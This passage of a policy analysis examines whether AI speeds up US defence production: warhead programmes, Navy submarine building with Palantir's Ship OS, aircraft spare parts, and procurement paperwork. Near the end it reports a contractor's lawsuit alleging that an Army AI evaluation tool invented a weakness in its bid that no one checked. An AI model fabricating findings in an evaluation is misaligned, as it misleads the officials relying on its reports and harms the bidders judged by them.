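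That link may still be the most promising of the plans, because it is meant to prevent rework. One group of organizations now designs a warhead and another makes it, so the design has to go back if the factory can't make a part reliably. Software that checked each design change against the factory's abilities could catch some of these problems before anyone built anything. Unclear handoffs can be expensive, as in NNSA's construction work at Savannah River, where a separate plutonium project stopped after builders, confused by imprecise requirements, installed steel reinforcement incorrectly. But the software would need accurate models of production, and the country has only just started making cores again.

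AI is meant to help researchers learn more from each experiment, so that they need fewer. Better scheduling could also help, since the Energy Department describes backlogs and slow preparation at its facilities. But AI can't produce data from a machine that does not exist yet. Scorpius, an underground X-ray machine in Nevada that will study plutonium without a nuclear explosion, has slipped from May 2030 to January 2033. JASON wants NNSA to speed it up. GAO traces the delay partly to activities missing from the original plan and partly to NNSA's decision to request $125 million less for the project in fiscal 2025, to pay for more urgent work. Resignations at the department then held up the review of the new schedule.

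AI can quickly narrow a long list of candidate materials, and robots can test the remaining ones around the clock. Engineers would still need evidence that a material will last for decades inside a warhead. They can speed up ageing in a laboratory, but then they have to show that accelerated ageing resembles natural ageing.

The paperwork target is the easiest to check, but paperwork takes up only part of the schedule. Officials told GAO that reviewing a final design and approving the budget and schedule can take about a year. If AI halved that year at Savannah River, it would save six months out of more than 14 years, or about 3.5%. Safety documents also take time later, when operators prepare to start the plant or change a process, so the total saving could be larger. That saving would depend on whether reviewers trusted the AI's analysis enough to spend less time checking it.

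Digitizing records of old nuclear tests could directly strengthen warhead certification. Much of the archive exists only as notes, printed reports and photographs, so current simulations may not use all of it. Data from more past tests would give scientists more ways to catch errors in a model, but the data would still come from old designs.

None of the five plans would add a second plutonium building or train another company to make gloveboxes. AI might help Los Alamos use its crowded building better, and the department proposes models to schedule work and allocate space. But to reach 80 cores a year there, the laboratory also needs the equipment and enough trained people to run it.

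### Aires Tide

In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it called the first tangible demonstration of Genesis (NNSA 2026). The three weapons laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant developed the vehicle with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and NNSA described both flights as successful. According to the agency, they developed it seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than with "traditional manufacturing".

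NNSA does not name the older vehicle or programme it used for comparison, give the time and cost of either, or say when work on Aires Tide began. If work began when Genesis did, in late November 2025, the team took about six months to reach its first flight, and "seven times faster" implies about three and a half years by the old methods. Boeing designed and flew the T-7A, a piloted jet, in only three years. If the assumed start date is right, NNSA was comparing Aires Tide with a slow process, and some of the gain may have come from abandoning that process. If work began earlier, the old methods' implied time is even longer.

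The announcement also doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, which can produce a few complicated parts without special tooling. That advantage is greatest for a handful of prototypes, because a long production run spreads the cost of tooling over many units. A 15-fold saving on a test vehicle is therefore weak evidence of what each unit would cost in a long production run.

Still, the gain claimed for Aires Tide covers design, prototype building and a first test, because the laboratories built a physical object and flew it. In the invented 12-year programme, design and prototypes take five years. Making both seven times faster would cut the total to about 7.7 years, even if nothing else changed. For the T-7A, whose later stages were longer, speeding up the 36 months of work before first flight sevenfold would have shortened the programme from 164 months to 133.

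A proof-of-concept vehicle avoids most of the later stages. No military unit has to maintain it or store it for 30 years. The team can choose a task that suits its tools and accept a fault that would keep a weapon out of service. Two drops can show that the vehicle flies as intended, but evaluators would need many more trials to establish how often it fails. If the trials are independent, two successes give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 78%. A warhead would also need nuclear safety approval, certification and a core from Los Alamos.

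NNSA plans to use the flight data to improve later systems made the same way. A more informative test would be to build one of those systems to a military requirement, take it through full qualification, and publish its dates and costs beside those of a similar older programme.

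## Submarines and spare parts: AI in production planning and logistics

Los Alamos has too little space and too few qualified suppliers to make warhead cores quickly. The US Navy has similar trouble building submarines, and it hopes AI can get more work out of existing yards, people and suppliers. In December 2025 it announced a $448 million investment in the Shipbuilding Operating System, or Ship OS, which uses software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Unlike the F-35 simulator, Ship OS uses current AI and is meant to speed up production. Submarine output is therefore a fairly direct test of whether planning software can relieve a factory bottleneck.

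### What Ship OS does

Only two American companies, General Dynamics Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, can build nuclear-powered ships. About 16,000 suppliers serve the submarine programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). The suppliers keep records in many systems, so a planner may learn that a part is late only when it fails to arrive.

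Yards and suppliers will keep their existing software, and Ship OS will combine the data, according to *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025). The data sources include old databases and the programs companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. A planner might see, for example, that a valve due in March will now arrive in May, which jobs need it, and what else the crew could do in the meantime. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain with AI* (2025) describes Ship OS as a way to organize parts orders and deliveries for the two builders and three public shipyards that repair submarines.

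The contract lasts two years and could extend the system to 100 suppliers. Much of Palantir's payment depends on results, such as delivering a particular valve in 10 months instead of 12, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production*. After the contract ends, the Navy expects the companies using the software to find it useful enough to pay for it themselves. Their decision will be some evidence of its value, but a supplier might pay for a tool that cuts its office costs even if no submarine arrives sooner.

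The Navy tried Ship OS at two yards in 2025. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) reports that Electric Boat cut submarine schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes, and that Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine cut its material reviews from weeks to under an hour. The announcement doesn't define a material review or give the number of schedules and reviews in the trials. Neither result measures how much more a shipyard worker gets done, although Mike Gallagher, who leads Palantir's defence business, told DefenseScoop that he thinks of Ship OS as "a software 'Iron Man' suit for every shipyard worker".

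### Submarine output since 2022

The Navy ordered two Virginia-class attack submarines a year from 2011 to 2024, but the yards have never built them that fast. Their best rate was nearly 1.9 a year, for about three years before the pandemic. Since 2022 they have built about 1.1 to 1.2 a year. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, put the June 2025 rate at one a year. Shephard's *Anduril's $6.6bn wager on fixing America's submarine bottleneck*, which followed an announcement in October 2026, still gave 1.1 to 1.2.

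In April 2025 the Navy blamed a shortage of skilled workers, late parts, too much work that needed correcting, and problems with the first boats of a new variant. Hiring at the builders had risen by 41% in 2023 and beaten its target in 2024, but production had not increased as the Navy expected. New workers need time to learn, so a yard can fill its vacancies and still lack skilled workers. A year later, the Navy's most senior officer described Virginia-class construction as stable but "currently underperforming" in his testimony, *The Posture of the United States Navy* (Caudle, 2026).

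The forecasts have slipped too. The U.S. Navy once aimed for two Virginias and one larger Columbia-class missile submarine every year by 2028. In May 2026 Caudle told Congress that the yards should reach that rate around 2032. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the submarine programmes, is aiming for 2031 or earlier, according to *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026). The Navy eventually wants about 2.33 Virginias a year, partly to replace the boats it plans to sell to Australia.

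Submarine deliveries may soon look better than the underlying pace. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that in mid-November the Navy expected two new Virginias within two months, which would make four in 14 months. By that count, the first two arrived at the end of 2025, and the yards then delivered none for more than ten months. Both 2025 boats were over three years late. All four were under construction long before the Navy bought Ship OS, so their delivery dates provide little evidence of its effect.

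The Navy does not appear to have published any 2026 figures on whether Ship OS has brought deliveries forward, reduced the number of late parts or cut rework. It has reported other improvements, including a rise in total submarine construction hours from 22 million in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026. If those are hours worked, some of the increase could be rework, so output may not have risen by the same proportion.

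Progress is easier to measure on the first Columbia-class submarine. At the pace of early 2026, the remaining work would have taken about four years, too long for delivery in 2028. By November the weekly pace had risen to nearly 2.5 times that level, which would cut the time for the same work to about 19 months. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) attributes the recovery to round-the-clock shifts, higher wages, better facilities and closer coordination with the yard and its suppliers. Ship OS could have helped with the coordination, but the other measures added labour and capacity. Some of the gain may also have come from diverting workers and space that the Columbia class shares with the Virginia class.

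### A task 960 times faster

Cutting schedule planning from 160 hours to 10 minutes makes it 960 times faster. If Electric Boat draws up such a schedule every week, the software would save about 8,300 hours of planners' time a year, or 0.04% of the 22 million hours that went into building submarines in 2025. By Amdahl's law, even faster software would save almost no additional time.

The Portsmouth result could matter more, although the Navy publicized it less precisely. A material review used to take weeks, probably mostly spent waiting. A one-hour review might bring a repair forward by weeks if the crew couldn't start until the review was complete. But the submarine would leave no earlier if the yard had always finished its reviews well before the crew needed the material.

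Faster planning could still increase output by reducing idle time in the rest of the workforce. A schedule that takes one planner four weeks is out of date by the time it is finished, because parts have been delayed and people have left. If software can produce the schedule in 10 minutes, the yard can redo it every morning. Suppose 20 pipefitters are due to work an eight-hour shift installing a pump that hasn't arrived. If the software detects the missing pump the night before and finds them work in another compartment, the yard avoids losing 160 hours of labor, about as much as it saves in planning time.

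Earlier warning of late parts helps only when the yard has an alternative. About 70% of the critical suppliers in submarine construction are the only source of what they make, according to the Congressional Research Service. A yard that learns in January that a casting due in June will be late can rearrange its work or send engineers to help the supplier, but it usually can't buy the casting elsewhere.

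An improvement at a supplier may not get the submarine finished sooner. Suppose a compartment needs a valve that takes 12 months and a pump that takes 14, and the yard orders both on the same day. Palantir could earn its payment by getting the valve delivered in 10 months, even though the compartment would still have to wait for the pump. This is another case of weakest-link production, so it would be better to tie payments to the arrival of complete sets of parts or to finished compartments.

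Software might also prevent mistakes, for example by giving a welder the current version of a drawing or detecting a recurring defect in one supplier's parts. Each prevented mistake saves the labour of removing the bad work and redoing it. Fewer mistakes would address the Navy's complaint about first-time quality, but the published pilot results include no defect rates.

Gaucher's own plan for raising output relies on other measures. He has told engineers to stop changing the Virginia's design except for safety or critical military needs, and he must approve the exceptions personally. He also wants outside companies to assemble more of the components, so that large sections reach the two main yards nearly complete. Moving work to more sites means more deliveries to coordinate, which is a good use for Ship OS. However, the design freeze suggests that faster AI design tools could slow the yard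 down if they make it easier to propose changes to a submarine already under construction.

### How much time would planning have to recover?

A rough calculation shows what planning software would have to achieve to close the gap alone. Suppose workers lose a share c of their time to poor coordination. This includes waiting for parts, instructions or space, and redoing work because someone did it in the wrong order. Suppose also that better planning recovers a share r of the lost time, and that output rises in step with productive time. Then

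new output = old output × (1 − c + rc) / (1 − c)

The table starts from 1.15 boats a year, the middle of the recent range.

| Working time lost to poor coordination | Boats a year if planning recovers half of it | Boats a year if planning recovers all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 20% | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| 42.5% | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 2.01 | 2.88 |

Perfect planning alone could raise output to two boats a year only if the yards and suppliers now lose at least 40% of their working time to poor coordination, assuming a current rate of 1.2 boats a year, or 45% if the rate is 1.1. If planning can recover only half of the lost time, they would have to be losing about 60%. To reach 2.33 boats a year with perfect planning, they would have to be losing about 51%.

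The Navy has not published a breakdown of how submarine workers spend their time, so outsiders cannot tell how close the true figure is. A very large loss is possible, since production fell by about 40% from its peak of nearly 1.9 boats a year, which is close to the amount that planning would have to recover. But some of that fall probably reflects inexperienced workers, a more complicated variant and labour that went to the Columbia class, none of which a better schedule would reverse.

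The calculation could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that labour limits the pace of construction. If a shortage of castings is the limit instead, workers would be idle during the recovered hours. But a few badly timed jobs can delay a whole submarine, and fixing those might bring its delivery forward by more than the hours involved would suggest.

Planning software would need to recover much less working time if shipyards also hired more workers. If construction hours rise by about a third, as they did from 2025 to 2026, Virginia output would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 boats a year. This assumes that the extra hours are as productive as the existing ones and are split proportionally between the two classes. Perfect planning would then need to recover 24% of working time to reach two boats a year. The assumptions about new workers are generous, but they show how software and hiring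 could together reach that rate when neither would alone.

Ship OS could also be worth buying even if it doesn't close the gap. It costs $448 million, about 9% of the price of one Virginia-class submarine and less than 5% of the more than $10 billion the Pentagon has already invested in the submarine industry. Oakley found that the department does not know how much more money the industry will need, which makes a cheap improvement in planning more attractive.

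The government is also paying for new physical capacity. Anduril, an American weapons company, plans to build a yard in Maryland that will make large components for Virginia-class submarines. Anduril will invest $3.7 billion, and the Navy will pay up to $2.9 billion more as the yard meets production targets, according to Marine Technology News' *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production* (2026). Operations should begin in 2030, so adding this kind of capacity takes more than three years even when site preparation starts immediately.

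### Predicting failures

Mechanics traditionally replace a weapon's parts at fixed intervals or after they break. Predictive maintenance tries to forecast when parts will fail. Sensors take readings such as heat and vibration, and a model compares them with the histories of failed parts to estimate how likely each part is to fail in the coming weeks. Supply staff can then send a replacement before, for example, an aircraft has to stop flying.

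If the part is ordered as soon as a warning comes, each day of warning cuts the aircraft's wait by a day, until there is no wait left. With 30 days' warning, a part that takes 20 days to arrive causes no wait. A part that takes 300 days still leaves the aircraft waiting for 270, only 10% less than without a forecast. Predictions about a single aircraft therefore help most when the part is already in stock somewhere.

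For parts with long lead times, a forecast for the whole fleet is more useful than one for each aircraft. If supply staff can estimate that about 40 aircraft will need a new pump next year, they don't need to know which ones. They can order 40 pumps now, provided they have the money and the manufacturer has the capacity.

False alarms limit the benefit too. Suppose 10 of a fleet's 1,000 pumps will fail next month. A model that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps will flag nine failing pumps and about 50 healthy ones, so only about 15% of its warnings will be right. Mechanics who replace every flagged pump will use nearly 60 spares to prevent nine failures and may leave other aircraft without any. When spares are scarce, mechanics need either a more accurate model or a quick inspection to confirm the fault.

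The number of Navy aircraft unable to fly their missions for lack of parts fell by 9% between August 2025 and April 2026, according to Kilby (2026), *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Military Readiness*, testimony by the Navy's second most senior officer. Kilby credits live displays of parts shortages, which let leaders intervene early, and records that track the reliability of individual parts. He also lists predictive modelling for air wings at sea, but the Navy was still "working to implement" it. Most of the drop therefore probably came from better information about existing shortages rather than from forecasting.

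A 9% reduction in aircraft waiting for parts also means a much smaller percentage gain in aircraft that can fly. If one aircraft in ten had been waiting for parts, the share would drop from 10% to 9.1%, returning fewer than one aircraft in a hundred to use. The testimony includes no comparison with squadrons that lacked the new tools, so other causes, such as more money for spares, could explain part of the change.

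### Where a correct forecast still has to wait

Caudle told the Senate that the Navy's goal of having 80% of its ships, submarines and aircraft ready for combat at short notice depends directly on the spare parts it has in stock. Congress had made $2.1 billion available for ship spares. A forecast can help the Navy spend that money on the right parts, but it cannot replace having them in stock.

When a part for a submarine is out of stock, crews often take one from another submarine. They did this more than 1,500 times on Virginia-class boats in 2021 and fewer than 800 times in 2025, according to Kilby, who credits a better supply of parts. This wastes labour because workers must remove the part from one submarine, fit it to another and later install a replacement in the first. Software can find a suitable donor quickly, but the donor then lacks the part.

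Another bottleneck for naval aircraft is the readiness of the carriers they fly from. A squadron with every spare part it needs still can't go to sea if its carrier is in a shipyard. Kilby describes carrier readiness as the most critical path to improving the readiness of naval aviation.

Shipyard delays also keep submarines out of service. The Navy aims to have about 20% of its attack submarines in major maintenance, but the average in fiscal 2024 was 34%, or 16 boats out of 47. The Congressional Research Service attributes the increase since 2012 mainly to a shortage of workers and space at the four government shipyards, and secondarily to missing parts. In fiscal 2022, 11 boats were in maintenance and another five were waiting to enter. By fiscal 2024 none was waiting, but 16 were in maintenance, and the number ready for operations had fallen from 33 to 31.

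Even if AI correctly predicts that a submarine's pump will fail, the Navy still needs a mechanic and space in a dry dock to repair it. The Navy's four public shipyards lost more workers than they expected in fiscal 2025 and hired fewer than they planned, which left them short of engineers and workers in critical trades. The Navy is building three new dry docks and modernizing three others, as part of a programme that will last more than 20 years.

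Forecasting repairs can help the Navy make better use of existing maintenance slots, because unexpected faults often keep ships in maintenance longer. Before the amphibious assault ship USS America entered maintenance, workers inspected 69 of its tanks to learn what repairs it would need. The Navy has also improved its models for predicting which slow-to-arrive materials such ships will need, so that it can order them earlier. AI could extend this approach, but some of the necessary data come from people opening up the ship, as they did in the tank inspections.

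Total submarine maintenance delays fell from 1,400 days in fiscal 2024 to 800 in 2025 and about 500 in 2026, according to Gossrow. The larger drop, from 2024 to 2025, came before the Navy announced its investment in Ship OS, although Portsmouth was already trying the software in 2025. Gaucher attributes much of the improvement to spare parts that the Navy had bought over the previous three years. The Navy has also cut supplier certification times by as much as 60% in some areas and merged hundreds of small contracts into a few larger ones.

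These gains suggest that the Navy can ease a shipyard bottleneck without new docks. It shortened the delays largely by having parts ready and removing paperwork, and planning software could help with both. But in April, only 62% of its attack submarines were ready for combat at short notice. Kilby expects the figure to reach 80% once only ten submarines are in shipyard maintenance.

The Army is applying similar software to ammunition. In September 2026 it gave Palantir a $48.1 million award to modernize how it manages its stocks (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). Such a system could stop one unit from running out while a depot elsewhere holds a surplus, and for that unit the transferred shells are as good as new production. It can't help when every depot is low. Kilby blames the Navy's shortage of Tomahawk and other missiles on combat use and on years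 of irregular funding that strained the production lines, and the Navy is now paying to expand the supply of explosives and rocket motors.

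## Contracts, budgets and approvals: AI in procurement paperwork

The Navy shortened some submarine delays by removing paperwork. Procurement consists largely of paperwork, and current AI can read and write documents well. If AI speeds up any stage besides design, it should be procurement. But officials also spend much of the process waiting for a bid, a vote or a signature, and AI that drafts documents affects that time only indirectly.

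### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the Army wants a new radar. An officer writes down what the radar must do, and senior officers have to agree. The Army asks for the money in its annual budget request, and Congress votes on it. Contracting staff then publish a solicitation, which describes the requirement and invites companies to bid. After reading the bids, checking the prices and negotiating, an official signs a contract. A losing company can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the award. Before the radar's software can run on a military network, another official has to accept its security risks.

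| Step | Writing and reading | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Describing the need and comparing ways to meet it | Agreement among senior officers |
| Budget request | Justifying the cost | The annual budget cycle and the vote in Congress |
| Solicitation | Drafting the request and its attachments | Companies preparing their bids |
| Evaluation | Reading bids and checking prices | Audits, and missing data from suppliers |
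| Negotiation and award | Revising terms and explaining the choice | Clearances and a signature |
| Protest, if any | Legal arguments and agency records | A ruling, within 100 days at GAO |
| Security approval | Recording safeguards and test results | An official's decision to accept the risk |

The best measurements cover the time from solicitation to signature. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) analysed about 235,000 Pentagon contracts and orders from fiscal 2019 to 2022, each worth more than $250,000.

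| Type of award | Median days from solicitation to signature |
|---|---|
| All awards | 41 in 2019, 32 in 2022 |
| Awards of $50 million or more | 185 in 2019, 255 in 2022 |
| Stand-alone contracts of $250 million or more | 322 |
| Research and development | 137 |
| Weapons and ammunition | 103 |
| Orders by the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies | Under 1 |

The typical award became 22% faster, but the typical large award became 38% slower. Large contracts barely affect the overall median because fewer than 1% of the stand-alone contracts were worth $250 million or more. An AI tool could therefore halve the Pentagon's median award time without any major weapon arriving sooner.

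For weapons, GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2018) examined a non-representative sample of 129 contracts and found a median time of about nine months, with a range from less than a month to more than four years. In a survey covering 37 of these contracts, officials said 23 had taken longer than they expected.

The 322 days for the largest contracts equal about 7% of a 12-year programme. A programme needs several contracts, so the possible saving could be larger. But the first big award often comes close to a programme's official start, so GAO's 12-year average may leave out the months before that award. For example, the T-7A's 21-month competition took place before its programme officially started.

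These figures also exclude the work on requirements and budgets. The Pentagon built a tracker to record 12 dates for each of its largest purchases, including four before the solicitation, but GAO found too many gaps in the data for it to be much use. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of the total time is spent writing and how much is spent waiting.

GAO's case studies show some of what officials wait for. One contractor took over ten months to submit a bid for Army aircraft maintenance, partly because the government changed the quantities, and then labour rates changed. An audit for a Navy radar contract took about five months, partly because subcontractors were late with their prices. AI could recalculate a bid within hours of a change in quantities, but it couldn't audit prices that a subcontractor had not sent. A company bidding on a radar jammer needed four months to complete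 its proposal, but officials lost no time because they started evaluating the parts they had.

### When faster writing shortens the wait

Budget requests have a yearly deadline, and an office that misses it usually has to try again the next year. Saving a month of writing therefore gains a full year for an office that would have missed the deadline by two weeks, but nothing for one that would have met it anyway. If offices finished their requests at random times, one in 12 would gain a year, for an average gain of one month. Offices plan around the deadline, so the average is probably lower. Faster writing would not make Congress vote sooner, and when Congress is late with a budget, its stopgap funding usually bars new programmes from starting.

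Other waits are queues, and these respond strongly to small changes. Suppose a contracting office's lawyer receives an average of A packages a month and can review C of them. In the simplest model of a queue, where packages arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time a package spends with the lawyer is

time in months = 1 / (C − A)

| Situation | Packages arriving per month | Packages the lawyer can review per month | Average time with the lawyer |
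|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9 | 10 | 1 month |
| AI helps the lawyer | 9 | 12 | 10 days |
| AI helps only the people who write packages | 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| AI helps both | 11 | 12 | 1 month |
| The office loses staff | 9 | 9.5 | 2 months |

The numbers are invented, and a real office would rush its most urgent packages, but the example illustrates why it matters who gets the software. A 20% gain for an overloaded reviewer cuts the wait by two-thirds, while a tool that lets everyone else write more can make the whole process slower. AI may therefore shorten waits caused by overwork, but not those caused by fixed dates or by disagreement between senior officers.

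### What the tools have done

The most widely used tool is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models. It had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials have used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). That probably saves staff time, but the number of users doesn't measure how soon contracts are ready.

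One Army contracting tool helps write the acquisition requirements package, the documents that state what the government is buying and how the purchase complies with the law. A package can run to hundreds of pages, and a change on one page may contradict another. The tool carries each change through the whole package. This cuts the work from weeks to hours or even minutes, according to the Army's own article, *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026). One Army office used a prototype for two supply contracts in fiscal 2025, and three contracting centres began wider tests in January 2026.

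Christ's article doesn't explain how the Army measured the saving or compare the award dates with those of similar purchases. Since this work comes before the solicitation, GAO's usual measure would not include the saving even if it were real. The measure might still reflect an indirect benefit, because a package with fewer contradictions should lead to fewer questions from bidders.

Another Army tool, FAST TRACK, compares bids with the solicitation and drafts findings about their strengths and weaknesses, according to the U.S. Army's *Accelerating the Edge*. A team at Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois adopted it days before bids closed for an important programme that was behind schedule. The team's director said the tool had helped to "get back on track" (Urbaniak, 2026, *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements*). This is the closest the Army has come to showing that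 AI brought an award date forward, but it did not say by how many days.

The same team had also changed its legal thresholds, used fewer evaluators and replaced some written proposals with oral presentations. It wrote nearly ten blanket justifications, so staff no longer had to write a new one each time a customer bought the same type of software. Because a blanket justification removes the later documents along with their reviews and signatures, it can save more time than an AI tool that drafts each document in a minute.

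Newer Army projects have even less of a track record. *Army Pilots AI-Assisted Army MAX Platform to Accelerate Service Acquisitions* (Jamison, 2026) describes a pilot for buying services that checks requirements, finds missing documents, helps prepare solicitations and posts notices, but it reports no measured savings. *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward* (McCreary and Stock, 2026) says a planned system called ATLAS is meant to save at least 40% of the time per contract. That would take about four months off the median for the largest contracts if the target refers to calendar time, but if it refers to staff hours, contracts might not be awarded any sooner.

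The clearest reported drop in calendar time probably had little to do with these tools. The Army's contracting centre at Aberdeen, Maryland, cut its average award time from 180 days to 100 and made some awards in 14, according to *AFCEA Army IT Day 2026* (2026), a blog post by the technology vendor DLT. Aberdeen began testing the requirements tool only in January 2026, the month the post appeared.

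Proponents have better evidence from the Defense Logistics Agency, which placed almost 90% of its larger orders on the day it requested them, often with the help of ordinary computer automation. It could do this because standing contracts had already settled the general terms. Those contracts took a median of 161 days to award, but each can cover many orders. The same approach could work for replacement parts or a second batch of a familiar missile. It would be much harder for a new radar, because the Army and the bidders would still have to agree on what the radar should do and who should pay if it failed.

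### Security approval of software

Before software can run on a military network, an official has to grant an authorization to operate. Engineers list the safeguards, assessors test them, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AI could collect the evidence, compare it with the rules and draft the authorization documents. It could also check each new version of the software and alert the assessors only to changes that could affect the risk.

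The Pentagon's January strategy treats these authorizations as one of the "blockers" to remove, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That target for AI software doesn't show that automation has made approvals faster, and there is less public evidence of time saved in approvals than in contracting. In August, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reported that the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status.

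Faster approval gets a weapon into service sooner only if the hardware is ready, so it should matter most for updates to weapons already in service. AI could also add to the assessors' work, because developers who write code faster may submit more versions. The queue would then grow unless the assessors' tools improved as quickly.

### Fewer staff

AI arrived in procurement as the Pentagon was losing many of the people who manage its purchases. Of 48 weapons programmes that GAO questioned for its 2026 review, 40 reported problems with their acquisition workforce and 37 reported staff reductions. Many employees left under a government scheme that paid them to resign. Most of the programmes that lost staff could not fully replace them, and 25 blamed a hiring freeze. Twelve reported heavier workloads.

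One programme lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them, leaving it at about 75% of its former strength. To do the same work, each person would have to be about 1.34 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to double the speed of about half the office's work to make up for the loss, which seems possible for an office that mainly reads and writes. Another programme said it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough to contribute, so software may well help sooner than a recruit would.

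Experience is harder to replace. Seven programmes told GAO that they had lost valuable institutional knowledge. An AI tool can draft a clause about who owns a weapon's software, but someone has to notice that a similar clause caused a dispute on the F-35. McCreary and Stock report that Army contracting leaders expect AI to increase the need for expert staff. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office create the same difficulty by leaving fewer people to check more AI-assisted work.

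### More bids and more disputes

Companies can also use AI to write their bids. If this makes bids cost less to write, more companies may submit them, and the bids may get longer. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives 20 bids of several hundred pages each. At 300 pages per bid, the evaluators would have 6,000 pages to read. If AI doubled both the length of the bids and the speed of reading, reading them would take as long as before.

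Officials are already worried about this. In May, the Department of Commerce (2026) advised government evaluators to make sure they spend enough time on viable vendors. It suggested requiring companies to disclose how much they had used AI in their bids, so that evaluators could better judge the expertise behind them. This advice is evidence of concern, but it doesn't measure the number of bids.

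Bid protests are easier to count, and they had not surged by September 2025. Companies filed 1,688 at GAO in fiscal 2025, 6% fewer than the year before and about 40% fewer than in 2016, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025). The law firm Covington (2025) attributes the latest fall to a drop in the number of contracts awarded, so the rate per contract may not have fallen. Protests rose at the Court of Federal Claims, where companies can also file them, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*. The figures end before the Army's wider tests of AI began.

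AI has already made some disputes worse. The law firm Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* found at least 20 public decisions from 2025 in which contractors' filings showed signs of AI misuse, such as false citations. That is few compared with GAO's 1,688 cases, but it counts only misuse that a judge or official noticed.

Trax International filed a lawsuit in July 2026 after losing a contract worth about $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range, a weapons test site in New Mexico. The company alleges that an Army AI tool invented a weakness in its bid and that nobody checked the claim, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army conceded that its records did not support the weakness. GAO had already rejected the company's protest in May, calling the error harmless.

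No one has yet proven whether AI caused the mistake. The Army says that the official who made the final choice did not use AI to evaluate the bids. But Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that, according to Trax, the Army refused to say whether the evaluation board had. No specific federal rule covers AI in bid evaluation. A lawyer quoted in the article expects agencies to need good records showing that a person reviewed the AI's findings. Keeping those records would use up some of the time saved.

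Occasional disputes would not cancel out a large time saving. Suppose an AI tool shortens every evaluation by 30 days and each additional protest delays an award by 100 days, the most GAO normally takes. The tool would lose time on average only if it caused additional protests on more than 30% of awards. A court case or a repeated evaluation could take longer and lower that threshold. For an urgent weapon, one such dispute could still matter more than the average effect across all awards.

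### How much of the delay buys scrutiny?

Some of the time goes to checks that find mistakes. About half of all protests at GAO end with some relief for the protesting company, often because the agency agrees to correct its decision. Agencies may sometimes give in just to avoid a fight, but the figure suggests that many complaints have some merit. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, argues that the Pentagon should keep testing, evaluation and oversight but modernize them, and warns that dropping important checks could endanger soldiers. Kane and Chaudhry think removing many old barriers is overdue, but not enough without more people and facilities to evaluate what the department buys.

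However, much of the delay involves no checking. The government waited ten months for a bid from the Army's maintenance contractor and learned nothing about the contractor's quality by waiting. A slow process also does not guarantee caution about spending, because officials often measure success by the amount spent, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

Some reviews may be unnecessary for simple purchases. Contracting officials asked to skip the Pentagon's peer review 14 times between fiscal 2016 and March 2018, and headquarters agreed every time, according to GAO. In two cases, officials said the waiver had saved time on a low-risk purchase with straightforward requirements. But officials probably asked for waivers mainly in easy cases, so these approvals are weak evidence of the value of a review for a complicated missile.

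AI is most useful where it shortens the wait for a check without weakening the check. In the Navy's radar contract, waiting for subcontractors' data added nothing to the audit's information about a fair price. Software that listed what subcontractors had to send, and flagged gaps on the day the data arrived, could have shortened the audit without changing the auditors' standards.

At the same time, the Pentagon is trying to reduce federal and defence procurement regulations to what the law requires, according to GovCIO Media's *DOW’s Acquisition Overhaul*, and in November 2025 it ordered a reform of how the services agree on requirements. Both changes will make it harder to isolate AI's effect on award dates.

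### CL-20: an invention without a buyer

Faster paperwork helps only if someone has decided to buy. The US Navy's laboratory at China Lake, California, developed an explosive called CL-20 in 1987, but almost 40 years later, many American weapons still rely on explosives from the Second World War era. Design did not hold CL-20 back, since the explosive already existed.

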